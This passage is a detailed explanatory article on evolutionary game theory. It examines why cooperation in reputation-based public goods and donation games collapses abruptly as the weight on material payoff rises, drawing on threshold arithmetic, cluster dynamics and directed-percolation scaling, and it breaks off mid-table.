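# How cooperation collapses into defection when payoff outweighs reputation

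## The games, the fitness rule and what counts as a phase transition

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when individuals copy, or descend from, those who do well. Much of it concerns cooperation, in which an individual gives up some payoff to benefit others. Defectors give up nothing and still receive the benefit, so in the simplest models they do better and cooperators disappear. One of the best-studied remedies is reputation, where people see who contributes and think well of them. In one family of models, how well an individual does depends on a mixture of material payoff and reputation. The payoff weight w sets the proportions, from reputation alone at w = 0 to payoff alone at w = 1.

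Cooperation in these models can fail abruptly as w rises. In *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) simulated 3,600 players on a square grid, starting with roughly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Without punishment, the whole population ended up cooperating when w was below 0.36. Past that value, the share of cooperators fell rapidly from 1 to 0. In *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition*, Yue, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of drop in a different game, near w = 0.4 on a grid and near w = 0.25 on a small-world network, where random long-distance links join players who would otherwise be far apart.

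A small change in w takes the population from nearly everyone cooperating to nearly no one. Some decline is expected when reputation counts for less, but such a sharp one needs explaining.

### Two games and the gain from free-riding

In the donation game, two players each decide whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, where b is larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns the following:

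| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Player defects | b = 3 | 0 |

In each column, the defector earns 1 more than the cooperator. This difference is the free-riding gain, the extra payoff a defector earns over a cooperator who faces the same co-players. In the donation game it always equals c, regardless of b. The game is a dilemma because defecting always earns more, yet two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. Against four neighbours in turn, the gain adds up to 4c.

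The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In a group of five, each cooperator pays 1 unit into a common pool. The pool then grows by a factor r, the multiplier, and all five members take equal shares whether or not they paid in. If n of the other four members cooperate, the payoffs are:

- for a cooperator, r(n + 1)/5 − 1
- for a defector, rn/5

The difference between the two payoffs, the free-riding gain, is 1 − r/5 per group, because a contributor gets back only r/5 of each unit contributed. With r = 3 and two other cooperators, a cooperator earns 3 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.8 and a defector earns 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, so the gain is 0.4. With four other cooperators, both payoffs are higher, but the gain is still 0.4.

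*Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) shows that a group of five faces a dilemma only when r lies between 1 and 5. Below 1, even universal cooperation loses money, and above 5, each contributor gets back more than the unit they paid in.

On a square grid, every player belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on the player and one on each of the four neighbours. A defector therefore earns 5 − r more in total than a cooperator with the same co-players, or 2 units more when r = 3. But a cooperator and a defector on a grid rarely have the same co-players, because two neighbours share only two of their five groups. A cooperator deep inside a patch of cooperators earns r − 1 in every group, while a defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing, so cooperators who cluster can survive even where free-riding is advantageous.

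### How strategies spread and how a reputation builds up

Nobody in these simulations reasons about the game. The computer picks a player at random, picks one of that player's neighbours, and compares their fitness, the quantity that decides whose strategy gets copied. The player then adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own fitness − other's fitness)/κ])

where κ is the noise. Suppose κ = 0.5, the value Zhang and colleagues use, and the player has fitness 1.0 against the neighbour's 1.5. The difference is −0.5, dividing by κ gives −1, and the probability of copying comes to about 0.73. With the two fitness values swapped it would be 0.27. Equal fitness gives an even chance, and a neighbour who is ahead by 2 gets copied 98 per cent of the time.

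When κ is close to zero, players always copy a fitter neighbour and never a less fit one. When κ is very large, they copy a neighbour about half the time, regardless of fitness. The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) attributes the noise between these extremes to mistakes, imperfect information and outside influences on how players judge one another.

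Zhang and colleagues print this formula with the two fitness values swapped, so taken literally it gives the chance that the neighbour copies the player. Their description in words matches the rule above, with the player certain to copy a fitter neighbour as the noise approaches zero.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, reputation is a score between 0 and 20 that rises by 1 each time a player contributes and falls by 1 each time the player does not. Because of the upper limit, someone who has cooperated for a thousand rounds has no higher score than someone who has cooperated for twenty. Copying a neighbour changes a player's strategy but not the score, so a cooperator with a score of 20 who turns defector still has 15 after five rounds. Yue and colleagues use limits of 0 and 2 and take the co-player's choice into account. A player gains twice as much reputation for cooperating with a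 defector as for cooperating with a cooperator, and loses twice as much for defecting against a cooperator as for defecting against a defector.

### Putting payoff and reputation into one number

Fitness combines the two:

f = w × payoff + (1 − w) × reputation

Zhang and colleagues write w as δ, and Yue and colleagues write it as m. The scales of payoff and reputation matter as much as the weight. Zhang and colleagues divide the reputation score by its maximum of 20, so the reputation gap (the average reputation of cooperators minus that of defectors) cannot exceed 1, while payoffs have no such cap. They also subtract a constant from everyone's score, which cancels out when two players compare themselves.

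At r = 3, a cooperator on the grid with two other cooperators in each of its five groups earns 5 × 0.8 = 4 and has the full reputation of 1. A defector with two cooperators in each of its five groups earns 5 × 1.2 = 6 and has a reputation of 0.

| Payoff weight | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.3 | 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 |
| w = 0.4 | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 2.4 + 0 = 2.4 |

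At w = 0.3 the cooperator is slightly fitter, and with κ = 0.5 the defector would copy the cooperator 55 per cent of the time. At w = 0.4 the defector is fitter, and the cooperator would copy the defector 60 per cent of the time. The order reverses at the weight where the free-riding gain multiplied by w equals the reputation gap multiplied by 1 − w. These biases are small, but a grid of 3,600 players goes through thousands of comparisons in each round of updating, so a consistent bias can spread one strategy through the whole population.

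Fitness in the weighted formula is best understood as whatever people admire and copy. The biological meaning, which refers to offspring, fits badly here because the formula gives no reason why a good reputation should produce children. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) separates two ways of modelling how a strategy spreads. It can spread through births and deaths, or culturally, when a person compares payoffs with somebody else and may adopt that person's strategy. The weighted formula belongs with the cultural kind. A low w would describe a community that takes its respected members as models even when their generosity has made them poorer, while a high w would describe one where people copy the rich and do not much mind how they got rich. Yue and colleagues take a similar view, treating material wealth and social recognition as joint sources of a person's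 influence.

*The Big Man Mechanism* models followers who tend to copy a prestigious leader. Followers of the same leader come to behave alike, and this similarity within groups helps cooperation spread. This makes the weighted formula seem less arbitrary, but the model does not specify the value of w in any actual society.

In the version without punishment, reputation affects only who gets copied. Nobody helps reputable players more or shuns disreputable ones. Yue and colleagues add a second effect by having two players with above-average reputations play a more valuable game with each other. So when cooperation collapses in their simulations, both effects together have failed to sustain it.

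### Phase transitions without the physics

Cooling water by one degree usually just makes it slightly colder, but at the freezing point it turns the water to ice. Physicists call such a change of state a phase transition. Researchers who simulate large populations have borrowed both the term and the methods from physics. Here they vary w, or sometimes the multiplier r, and measure the share of cooperators after the population has settled down. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, ran each simulation for 10,000 steps, took the share over the last 500, and averaged 20 runs.

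In a continuous transition, the share of cooperators falls to zero without a jump, even if the fall is steep. In the public goods game on a grid without reputation, for example, Perc and colleagues report that cooperators die out when r is below 3.74, live alongside defectors between 3.74 and 5.49, and take over above 5.49. Both transitions are continuous, so only a few cooperators survive just above 3.74.

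In a discontinuous transition, the share of cooperators jumps from one value to another without passing through those in between. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, all players defect when r is below the group size and all cooperate when r is above it. For groups of five, the share jumps from 0 to 1 at r = 5.

A jump and a continuous change can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* includes simulations of this well-mixed game with 1,024 players and occasional mutation (random changes of strategy). The jump at r = 5 appeared as a slope. Cooperation began to rise well before r reached 5, and the shape of the curve depended on the mutation rate. A smooth curve therefore doesn't rule out a jump. A continuous fall can also look like a jump if it is steep enough and the points on the graph are widely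 spaced.

Players who imitate can copy only strategies that somebody around them is using, so cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator has gone. Populations made up entirely of defectors or entirely of cooperators are therefore absorbing states, which imitation alone cannot leave. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that any finite population of imitators eventually reaches such a state, although the wait grows very rapidly with population size. A little mutation lets the population leave, because it keeps reintroducing the lost strategy.

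Some games are bistable, meaning that two outcomes are stable under the same conditions and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. The textbook case is the stag hunt, in which the best reply is to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed a version with 20 players. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each, while in a mixed pair the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 1. The two strategies earn the same when there are 11 cooperators. With more than 11, cooperators earn more than defectors and tend to take over, and with fewer they tend to vanish. Chance can reverse either tendency in so small a population, but the threshold becomes sharper as players copy successful strategies more reliably. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*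 (2026) found the same dependence on the starting point in a stag-hunt model, where a high initial share of cooperators led to universal cooperation.

Bistability often appears as hysteresis, in which cooperation is lost at one value of a parameter and returns only at another. *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games* (2020) gives a clear example in which players take part in two public goods games with separate multipliers. As the second multiplier rose slowly from 2.8, the share of players cooperating in both games jumped at 3.08. As it fell again, cooperation stayed high below 3.08. When the first multiplier was small, the share followed the same path in both directions, so there was no hysteresis.

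How far the parameter changes can also affect whether the change in cooperation is reversible. In *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013), a study of the prisoner's dilemma on networks, cooperation followed different paths as the parameter slowly rose and fell over a limited range. When the range was wide enough to push cooperation almost to zero or almost to one, the path became fully reversible.

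A fair test for hysteresis has to keep a few cooperators in the population, through mutation or by adding them back by hand. If an experimenter raises w until the last cooperator has gone and then lowers it again, pure imitation keeps cooperation at zero for every value of w, because there are no cooperators left to copy. This looks like extreme hysteresis, but it would happen whether the original collapse was continuous or not.

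### Four accounts of the collapse

Researchers' models suggest four different explanations for the sudden loss of cooperation as w rises.

1. Reputation can add only a limited amount to fitness, so there is a value of w at which the free-riding gain outweighs it and defectors become the ones to copy.
2. Cooperators survive in clusters that shrink and die out as w rises, so the decline is steep but continuous, like the fading of an epidemic (physicists call this class of transition directed percolation).
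3. Cooperation sustains itself only above a critical mass of cooperators, and a rising w lifts that requirement until the existing share falls short and the population tips into defection.
4. Reputation protects cooperators only through the way others treat them, so cooperation fails once good treatment no longer makes up for the cost of cooperating.

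## The view that free-riding gains overtake a fixed reward for reputation

The simplest account of the collapse is arithmetical, a matter of weighing a capped reward for reputation against a fixed gain from free-riding.

Zhang and colleagues argue that at low w, fitness in their simulation consists mainly of reputation, which defecting damages, so cooperation spreads until it fills the population. At high w, they argue, fitness consists mainly of payoff, and the extra income from free-riding lets defectors spread instead. According to *Reputation and payoff integration through interaction diversity enhances cooperation* (2025), many studies of the public goods game on a grid combine payoff and reputation in the rule for copying, so the explanation should apply to more than one model if it is right.

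This explanation best fits the runs without punishment, because reputation then affects only who gets copied. Zhang and colleagues turned off punishment by setting the reputation threshold to zero. Fines apply only in groups whose average score falls below the threshold, and no average can fall below zero.

Zhang and colleagues print their copying rule with the two fitness values swapped, but they cannot have run their simulations that way. Players following the printed rule would tend to copy less fit neighbours. At very low w, they would copy the players with the worst reputations and the population would end up defecting, whereas the simulated population cooperated. The error may come from an earlier paper they cite for comparison, *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009), which uses the same formula for the chance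 that a player passes its own strategy on to a neighbour.

### Where the balance tips

Zhang and colleagues give no formula for the threshold, but their definitions lead to one for a well-mixed population. There, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of co-players on average. Each player belongs to five groups, so a defector earns 5 − r more than a cooperator in total. The cooperator has the better reputation, by an average of g, the reputation gap. The cooperator's lead in fitness is therefore

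(1 − w)g − w(5 − r)

which is zero at

w* = g / (g + 5 − r)

The threshold w* is the reputation gap g divided by the sum of g and the free-riding gain. Cooperators are fitter than defectors below w* and less fit above it. Since g cannot exceed 1 in Zhang and colleagues' model, w* cannot exceed 1/(6 − r).

| Multiplier r | Free-riding gain over five groups | Highest possible w* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
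| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

The last row agrees with the game without reputation, in which a well-mixed population switches between defection and cooperation at r = 5.

The threshold depends heavily on the scale of the reputation score. If Zhang and colleagues had divided the score by 10 instead of 20, the largest possible gap would be 2, and the threshold at r = 3 could be as high as 0.5. If they had not divided it at all, the gap could reach 20 and the threshold 0.91. So the 0.36 from their simulation can't be used to estimate how much weight a real community can give to money before people stop contributing.

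The account also depends on the limits on the score, which cap the reward for reputation. Without them, a steady cooperator's lead over a steady defector would grow by 2 points every round and eventually outweigh any free-riding gain, unless w were exactly 1.

### Why everyone switches together

When w passes w*, cooperation collapses completely instead of settling at a lower level. The threshold alone doesn't explain this. To see why it happens, we can compare a well-mixed population in which 90 per cent of players cooperate with one in which 10 per cent do, with r = 3 and a reputation gap of 1 in both.

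| Share of cooperators | w | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Cooperator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 3.34 | 3.24 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 4.12 | 4.32 | −0.2 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.48 | −0.2 |

Having more cooperators around makes everyone much better off, but it helps cooperators and defectors equally, so the gap between the two groups depends on w and not on how many people cooperate. At w = 0.3, cooperators are ahead however rare they are, and they spread until no defectors remain. At w = 0.4, defectors are always ahead, and cooperation declines until no one cooperates. Each player then earns nothing, compared with 10 units when everyone cooperated.

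The standard equation for such a population makes the same point. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, review the replicator equation, which describes how strategies spread in a very large population. For two strategies, with x as the share of cooperators, it becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (cooperator's lead in fitness)

The factor x(1 − x) is zero only when everyone does the same thing, so x can stay constant in a mixed population only if the lead is zero. With a fixed reputation gap, the lead is zero only at w*. There it is zero for every x, so x stays at whatever value it has.

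A population of 3,600 is finite, so chance could blur the jump, but only slightly. Traulsen and Hauert give a formula for games in which switching strategy changes a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do. If D is the cooperator's lead in fitness, i cooperators in a population of N take over with probability

(1 − exp(−iD/κ)) / (1 − exp(−ND/κ))

With 1,800 cooperators out of 3,600 and κ = 0.5, a lead of 0.0013 gives them a 99 per cent chance of taking over, and a deficit of the same size gives them a 1 per cent chance. At r = 3 the lead changes by 0.003 for each change of 0.001 in w, so the outcome goes from nearly certain cooperation to nearly certain defection within a range of w narrower than 0.001, which would look like a vertical line on any ordinary graph.

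Slow convergence would not blur the threshold much either. At w = 0.33, just below the threshold for r = 3, cooperators lead by 0.01. If each player compares itself with one other per round, cooperators would need about 800 rounds to grow from half the population to all but one player. Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations for 10,000 rounds.

The jump is not self-reinforcing, because a decline in cooperation does not make defecting more attractive. It also has no hysteresis. If w rises past w*, where cooperation is lost, and then falls back, cooperation returns also at w*, provided that a few cooperators remain for others to copy.

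All of this depends on the free-riding gain being the same whatever the share of cooperators, which is true only when each contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, studied a game based on payoff alone in which each further contribution may add less or more than the one before. When every contribution added the same amount, they found the usual jump in cooperation where r equals the group size. When each added less than the one before, cooperation changed continuously, and the two strategies coexisted over a range of r.

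Adding a full reputation gap of 1 to their payoff formula shows how easily a sudden collapse of cooperation at a single value of w can become gradual. Suppose r = 3 and each further contribution adds only 90 per cent as much as the last. When cooperators are rare, the free-riding gain over five groups is still 2. When nearly everyone cooperates, one more contribution adds less, and the gain rises to about 3.03. Defectors can then invade a cooperating population once w passes 0.25, but they cannot eliminate the last cooperators until w passes 0.33. Between these values, the share of cooperators falls gradually from 1 to 0. If each contribution added more than the last, the outcome could instead depend on the starting share of cooperators, as in accounts based on a critical mass.

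### The grid does better than the formula

Zhang and colleagues do not state which multiplier, r, they used when they varied w. The formula gives a threshold of 0.36 only if r is at least 3.2, which their other results rule out. In separate runs at w = 0.5, also without fines, cooperators survived only when r was at least 2.8. When they varied w, cooperation dropped rapidly to zero after w passed 0.36. If it had reached zero by w = 0.5, r must have been below 2.8. They may well have used r = 2.5, as they did when they followed populations over time.

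A well-mixed population would stop cooperating by w = 0.286 at r = 2.5, and by w = 0.3125 even at r = 2.8. On the grid, however, the whole population kept cooperating up to about w = 0.36.

The runs at w = 0.5 show a larger difference. There the formula requires r to be at least 4, and the grid needed only 2.8. (The caption to the relevant graph assigns 2.8 to a fine of 0.5 and 1.1 to no fine at all, but this order must be a mistake. The text gives 2.8 for no fine, and a run without fines at r = 2.5 ended with no cooperators.)

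The grid must be helping cooperators, probably because they form clusters and so benefit from one another's contributions more than defectors do. Clusters help even without reputation. In the payoff-only game, Perc and colleagues found that cooperators survive above a multiplier of r = 3.74 on a grid, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population. Zhang and colleagues describe their results without fines as similar to those of Szolnoki and colleagues, whose model has no reputation. The similarity can only be in the general shape of the curve, because reputation had lowered the multiplier that cooperators needed from 3.74 to 2.8.

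The reduction of 0.94 appears to match very closely what a fixed reward would produce. At w = 0.5, payoff and reputation count equally, so a full reputation gap is worth 1 unit of payoff. Raising the multiplier r by 1 also improves a cooperator's position by 1 unit relative to a defector with the same co-players, and it makes each cooperating neighbour more valuable. A reward worth 1 unit should therefore lower the required multiplier by roughly 1 at most.

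But the starting point should be somewhat higher than 3.74, because a lower w makes players less responsive to differences in payoff as well as giving reputation more influence. Halving every payoff affects payoff comparisons in the same way as doubling the noise κ. Szolnoki and colleagues found that, in groups of five on a grid, more noise raises the multiplier that cooperators need. In *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021), multiplying the payoffs by 0.266 raised the survival threshold from 3.74 to 4.33, with no reputation involved.

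When payoffs are multiplied by 0.5, the threshold without reputation should therefore lie between 3.74 and 4.33, so reputation contributes at least 0.94 and possibly as much as 1.5. If its contribution is well above 1, a fixed reward added to the ordinary benefits of clustering cannot account for all of it. Reputation may also help the clusters last.

In Yue and colleagues' model, cooperation gave way to defection more sharply on a small-world network than on a grid, which fits this picture. Long-distance links bring a network closer to a well-mixed population, in which clusters cannot protect anyone, so one would expect a sharper collapse. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because reputation in their model also affects which game two players play.

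### Reputations lag behind behaviour

The formula gives only an upper limit on w*, because the reputation gap is often smaller than 1. Zhang and colleagues gave every player a random starting score between 0 and 20, whether the player began as a cooperator or a defector. The average gap therefore starts at zero, so reputation initially gives cooperators no advantage, while free-riding raises a player's payoff from the first round.

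If nobody changed strategy, the gap would grow to about 0.44 after 5 rounds, 0.75 after 10, and 1 after 20. At r = 3 and w = 0.3, cooperators need a gap of at least 0.86 to be ahead. Defectors would therefore be fitter for the first 12 rounds, even though w is below the supposed threshold of 0.333.

Players keep their reputation scores when they change strategy. A respected cooperator who starts defecting has both a high reputation and a free-rider's payoff, which makes that player especially attractive to copy. A defector who starts cooperating contributes in full immediately but gains reputation only later. Both kinds of switch narrow the average reputation gap between cooperators and defectors.

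The effect can be very large in a well-mixed population. Suppose that half the players cooperate, that the two strategies are equally fit on average, and that each player compares itself with one other per round. Half of these comparisons involve a player with the opposite strategy, and about half of those lead to a switch, so about a quarter of each group changes strategy every round. This exchange halves the difference between the two groups' average scores. The next round of play widens the difference by 2 points, since cooperators gain 1 and defectors lose 1. The difference is stable at 4 points, because switching reduces it to 2 and the next round brings it back to 4.

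A gap of 4 points out of 20 is only 0.2 on the fitness scale. At r = 3, that would lower the threshold from 0.333 to about 0.09. The limits at 0 and 20 would reduce the gap slightly, because players at a limit cannot move beyond it.

Reputation scores are probably much further apart on the grid. A player inside a patch of cooperators has only cooperators to copy, so it keeps cooperating and soon reaches a score of 20. Those surrounded by defectors likewise keep defecting and drift down to 0. Players switch strategies only where cooperators and defectors meet. Clusters would then help cooperators by raising their payoffs and giving their reputations time to build up.

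There is some sign of the delay in the runs where Zhang and colleagues did impose fines. Cooperation fell at first, then recovered and stabilized after about 100 steps. The researchers suggest that the random starting positions and scores gave defectors an early advantage. It is unclear how much of the initial fall was due to reputation, because cooperators also start scattered across the grid and need time to form clusters.

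If the gap depends on how often players switch, the reward is not quite fixed. The formula still works with the actual gap, but using it requires knowing how the gap changes as cooperation declines. If the gap shrinks along with the share of cooperators, the population may need a critical mass of cooperators to sustain cooperation.

### When the stakes rise instead

By the same arithmetic, cooperation can collapse without any change in w. If each contribution is s units instead of 1, the returns also grow by a factor of s. The free-riding gain becomes s(5 − r), while the reputation gap still cannot exceed 1. With r = 3, doubling the contribution lowers the highest possible threshold from 0.333 to 0.2, and multiplying it by five lowers the threshold to 0.09. A well-mixed population with w = 0.3 and a full reputation gap would cooperate at the original contribution and collapse once it had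 risen by about 17 per cent. Everyone would gain more from universal cooperation than before, but the reward for a good reputation would no longer outweigh the gain from free-riding.

A similar paradox appears in a model without reputation scores or a payoff weight. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let the payoffs of a game evolve along with the players' strategies. Players repeatedly play a donation game with cost C and benefit B. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Players can therefore respond to how others have treated them, which sustains cooperation.

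Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 players, starting with B = 3 and C = 1. While only strategies could change, cooperative ones quickly became dominant. Then they allowed small random changes to the payoffs as well, on the condition that a larger benefit also brought a larger cost. In their main example B always equals 1.25C + 1.75, which gives values such as these:

| Cost C | Benefit B | Reward for mutual cooperation, B − C | Ratio B/C |
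|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

In a population of cooperators, players with higher stakes earn more from each other, so the stakes rise. But the cost of cooperating grows proportionally faster than the benefit, so the ratio of benefit to cost (B/C) falls. Stewart and Plotkin proved that this ratio determines which cooperative strategies can resist invasion. As it fell, cooperation collapsed and defectors came to dominate, even though the reward for mutual cooperation was still growing. The average payoff often fell too.

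Under their conditions, fewer cooperative strategies resist invasion as B/C falls, and more defecting ones do. One example is a strategy that always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates half the time after a co-player has exploited it. Its other two probabilities are those of cooperating after it exploits a co-player and after mutual defection. When B/C is 3, the strategy resists invasion for almost any values of these two probabilities. When B/C is 1.5, the first must be below 0.75 and the second below 0.25, which leaves about 19 per cent of the possible combinations.

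The collapse also occurred when selection was weak and when payoffs changed less often than strategies, but it depended on the rule for changing payoffs. Cooperation remained stable when the benefit could rise without raising the cost, and cooperative strategies became more common when costs rose faster than benefits.

In another version, a cooperator facing a defector could evolve to recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation collapsed at first, but the game then became a snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. Most players ended up alternating between cooperation and defection.

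Stewart and Plotkin suggest marine bacteria of the family Vibrionaceae as a natural example. These bacteria release iron-gathering molecules that their neighbours can also use. Some mutations change how much a bacterium contributes, and others improve its iron uptake but use more energy. Defectors are often common in such populations, which is consistent with the model but could have other explanations. In *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), a news report on the study, Stewart said that the work left "a less sunny view of the evolution of cooperation". According to the report, experiments with microbes could test the theory.

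Stewart and Plotkin's game only partly resembles the reputation model. In their game, a larger benefit helps protect cooperation because a defector risks losing the co-player's help in later rounds. It has no such effect in a well-mixed donation game with a fixed reputation gap, where the free-riding gain is always C. Their result supports the general idea that rising stakes can outgrow whatever sustains cooperation, but it doesn't show where a collapse in w should occur.

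## The view that cooperation declines continuously as clusters of cooperators die out

In a well-mixed population with a fixed reward for reputation, everyone switches to defection at a single value of w. On a grid, cooperators can hold some neighbourhoods while defectors hold others. According to the second account of the collapse, these pockets of cooperators shrink and die out as conditions worsen, so cooperation declines continuously, even if very steeply.

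Most of the evidence comes from games without reputation. Researchers made conditions harder for cooperators by raising the payoff for exploiting them or by lowering the multiplier, and studied how the last cooperators disappeared.

### How a cluster protects its members

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, studied one of the simplest of these games, in which players on a square grid play a prisoner's dilemma with each of their four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T > 1 (the temptation to defect) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player also plays itself once, which gives every cooperator an extra 1. Players then copy one another by the usual imitation rule, one player at a time.

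What a player earns depends on where it stands:

| Player | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator inside a cluster | 5 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge of a cluster | 4 |
| Cooperator at a corner of a cluster | 3 |
| Cooperator surrounded by defectors | 1 |
| Defector touching one cooperator | T |

A lone cooperator rarely lasts. With T = 1.5 and κ = 0.1, it would copy a defecting neighbour 99 per cent of the time. Cooperators have the advantage along a cluster's straight edge, because each has three cooperating neighbours, while each defector opposite has only one cooperator to exploit. Defectors there tend to copy the cooperators, so the cluster grows. Researchers call this protection network reciprocity.

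A cluster of cooperators grows less easily as T rises. Suppose two neighbouring defectors along a straight edge of the cluster have just become cooperators, forming a bump. Each earns 3. The defector next to the bump touches one cooperator in the bump and one in the old edge, so it earns 2T. If T is below 1.5, this defector earns less than the cooperators in the bump and tends to copy them, so the new row spreads along the edge. If T is above 1.5, the cooperator at the end of the row tends to copy the defector, and the row shrinks. Cooperators at nearby corners of the cluster are then at risk too, since they also earn only 3.

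In simulations with a noise level of κ = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke found that the share of cooperators fell especially steeply near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, and these drops became sharper as they reduced the noise. At T = 1.4 about half the players still cooperated. At higher values the cooperators lived in scattered colonies that drifted, changed shape, split, merged and sometimes vanished. The last colonies disappeared at T = 1.847.

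### Why cooperation often falls before it recovers

Clusters take time to form. If a simulation starts with cooperators scattered at random, cooperators and defectors have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, so defectors usually earn more and spread. Isolated cooperators die out first. Cooperators who happened to start close together survive, and their clusters can then expand.

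Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, call these two stages the enduring and expanding periods. They simulated 10,000 players who all simultaneously copied their most successful neighbour. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, starting with more cooperators did not always lead to more cooperation. When about 15 per cent cooperated at first, a few clusters survived and grew until they filled nearly the whole grid. When 85 per cent did, many more clusters survived, but they blocked each other's growth and left defectors in the gaps between them. With fewer than 15 per cent, cooperation usually died out during the enduring period.

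*Effect of Heterogeneous Investments on the Evolution of Cooperation* describes the same fall and recovery in a public goods game with r = 5. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, half the players on a 40 × 40 grid cooperated at first, but the cooperators soon dwindled to a few small islands, which then grew. Cluster formation could therefore explain much of the dip that Zhang and colleagues saw in their runs with fines.

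The outcome of Shigaki and colleagues' simulations depends on the starting share of cooperators because their copying rule is deterministic. Szabó and Fáth report that when players in the prisoner's dilemma update one at a time and sometimes make mistakes, the population settles at a level of cooperation that does not depend on where it started. A small population may still lose all its cooperators by chance during the dip.

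### Why the last cooperators resemble a dying epidemic

Near the threshold, cooperation spreads much as a disease does. A player can pick it up only from a neighbour, clusters of cooperators can die out, and once they have all gone, cooperation cannot return. Physicists have studied this kind of extinction in detail with the contact process, a model in which infected sites on a grid infect their neighbours at one rate and recover at another. As the infection rate falls towards a critical value, the share of infected sites falls continuously to zero.

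In two dimensions the decline follows a simple law close to the threshold:

share ≈ A × (distance to the threshold)^0.583

The constant A and the position of the threshold differ from model to model, but the exponent stays at about 0.58. Models that share this exponent and several others belong to the directed percolation class. Physicists conjecture that a system belongs to this class if it has a single absorbing state, only short-range contacts and no special symmetries. They reason that close to extinction, only the splitting, merging and dying of colonies matters, whatever game produces them.

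Cooperation games offer a good test because either strategy can die out, cooperators when T is high enough and defectors when it is low enough. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, and each of its neighbours earns 4, so a neighbour soon copies it. Each of the two defectors now earns only 3T. If T is below 4/3, this is less than their cooperating neighbours earn, and one of the pair soon turns back. Defectors therefore form small groups that wander across the grid. These groups merge when they meet, and some vanish by chance. For example, at T = 1.2 and κ = 0.5, a lone defector that compares itself with a cooperating neighbour copies it 17 per cent of the time. Defectors can therefore disappear even though each lone defector earns more than the cooperators next to it.

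Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, looked for the same law in the public goods game, on grids of between 160,000 and 4 million players. They also tried a version with a third strategy, the loner, who stays out of the game and collects a small fixed income. These are the exponents from the two studies:

| Study | Game | Who dies out | Threshold | Exponent |
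|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Tőke | Prisoner's dilemma, κ = 0.1 | Cooperators | T = 1.847 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| Szabó and Tőke | Prisoner's dilemma, κ = 0.5 | Cooperators | T = 1.664 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| Szabó and Tőke | Prisoner's dilemma, κ = 0.5 | Defectors | T = 1.269 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Szabó and Hauert | Public goods game | Cooperators | r = 4.526 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| Szabó and Hauert | Public goods game with loners | Loners | r = 4.601 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |

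All five agree with directed percolation within their margins of error. The thresholds are far less consistent. Szabó and Hauert found that cooperators needed a multiplier of 4.526, while Perc and colleagues report 3.74, but Szabó and Hauert counted each player's payoff from one group instead of five, used less noise and added a small penalty for switching strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the game against oneself has a large effect on the threshold. Without self-play, Szabó and Fáth show cooperators dying out at T = 1.073 with κ = 0.4, and the exponent is again about 0.58. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) confirmed the directed percolation class on triangular grids of up to 16.8 million players.

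### How a continuous decline can look like a jump

With an exponent below 1, the curve steepens as the share of cooperators approaches zero and becomes vertical at the threshold. When the distance to the threshold shrinks tenfold, the share of cooperators falls to about 26 per cent of its previous value (a factor of 10^−0.583). With an exponent of 1, the usual value for a continuous transition in a well-mixed population, it would fall to 10 per cent. On a grid, more cooperators therefore remain until very close to the threshold, and the final drop is more sudden.

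Suppose that cooperators die out at w = 0.4, and that 40 per cent of players cooperate at w = 0.3. If the law held over this whole range, the shares would be:

| w | Distance to the threshold | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 27% |
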